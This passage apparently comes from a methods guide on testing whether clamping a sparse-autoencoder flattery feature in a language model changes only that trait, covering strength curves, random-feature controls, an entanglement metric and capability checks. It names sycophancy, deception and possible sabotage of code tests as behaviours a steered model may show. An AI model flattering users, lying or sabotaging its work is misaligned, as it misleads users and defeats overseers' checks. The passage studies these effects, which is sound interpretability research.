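The next test is a strength curve. The researcher measures flattery, coherence and everything in the later tests at perhaps eight strengths, including zero. Data about the trait can't replace this step. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviors, found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had no meaningful relation to how well the resulting dense vector steered. A clean curve has a range of strengths over which flattery rises steadily while the other measures stay flat. The shape can also hint at the cause of a side effect. One that grows from the lowest strengths is more likely to come from overlapping or linked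 concepts, and one that appears suddenly, along with a loss of coherence, is more likely to be general damage.

Clamping random features shows how much of the result any disturbance would cause. These features should come from the same dictionary, be active about as often as the flattery feature, and push the activation equally far. Random directions are too weak a comparison because models hardly react to them. Ong and colleagues found that such directions changed behavior scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. Real features can have much larger effects. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), clamping a selected group of features improved one model's reasoning, but in two other models similarly selected groups did worse than random groups.

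If the effect is specific, clamping the random features produces almost no flattery, and clamping the flattery feature causes no more side effects than clamping the random ones. To account for selection, a researcher who tried 40 candidates and kept the best should compare it with the best of 40 random features, not with their average.

The fourth test compares the clamp with a dense steering vector, with both tuned to produce the same rate of flattery. If the clamp is the cleaner method, it will change the model's other behavior less. If both change it equally, the clamp may still have few off-target effects, but they can't be attributed to the sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

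For unrelated traits, the researcher should write the list before looking at any results. It should include answer length, since so many of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found involved longer or shorter answers. It should also include political opinions, because of the Sonnet results, and other bad traits, such as deception. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, offer a way to combine such measurements. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on test $d$ and $y_d'$ is the steered one, then over $n$ tests the total is

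$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d' - y_d\big)^2}$$

One study steered three small models with several methods, mostly dense vectors, and found that social behaviors, including sycophancy, were the most vulnerable to side effects. Steering against false claims also moved political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

The formula can hide a single large change, because one trait that moves 30 points among ten gives the same total as ten traits that each move about 9.5. The total is also never zero in practice. With 100 yes-or-no answers per trait in each condition and rates near 50%, chance alone produces about 7 points. A result is therefore clean if the total is no larger than the difference between two runs of the unsteered model and no single trait stands out. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which behaviors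 belong to the trait. Leaving a user's mistake uncorrected, for example, might count as part of flattery or as a side effect, and a researcher who decides after seeing the results would be tempted to choose whichever makes the feature look better.

The last test checks whether clamping reduces the model's general capability. MMLU is a reasonable start because there is nobody to flatter in its questions, so a drop in accuracy can't be part of the trait. If clamping induces only the trait, the score stays within noise of the unclamped model's. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), clamping features to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also made it refuse safe requests more often and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning.

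Multiple-choice questions can miss damage to writing, so the test should also include ordinary requests with long answers. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, steered to be less toxic. Steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks, from 23.0 to 48.6. A judge preferred the steered answers only 38% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Sparser steering lowered perplexity to 27.2, but the judge still preferred its answers only 40% of the time, so fluent text alone doesn't show that the answers are as good.

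MMLU is a poor capability test for a deception feature, because a model that lies about facts will fail it even if its knowledge is intact. A better test could use tasks in which a lie has no obvious form, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. If the clamped model's code works as often as before while its factual answers turn false, the clamp probably hasn't damaged its abilities. If the code breaks too, the model may be sabotaging its work or may just be impaired, and comparing the results with those from clamping random features would help to tell which.
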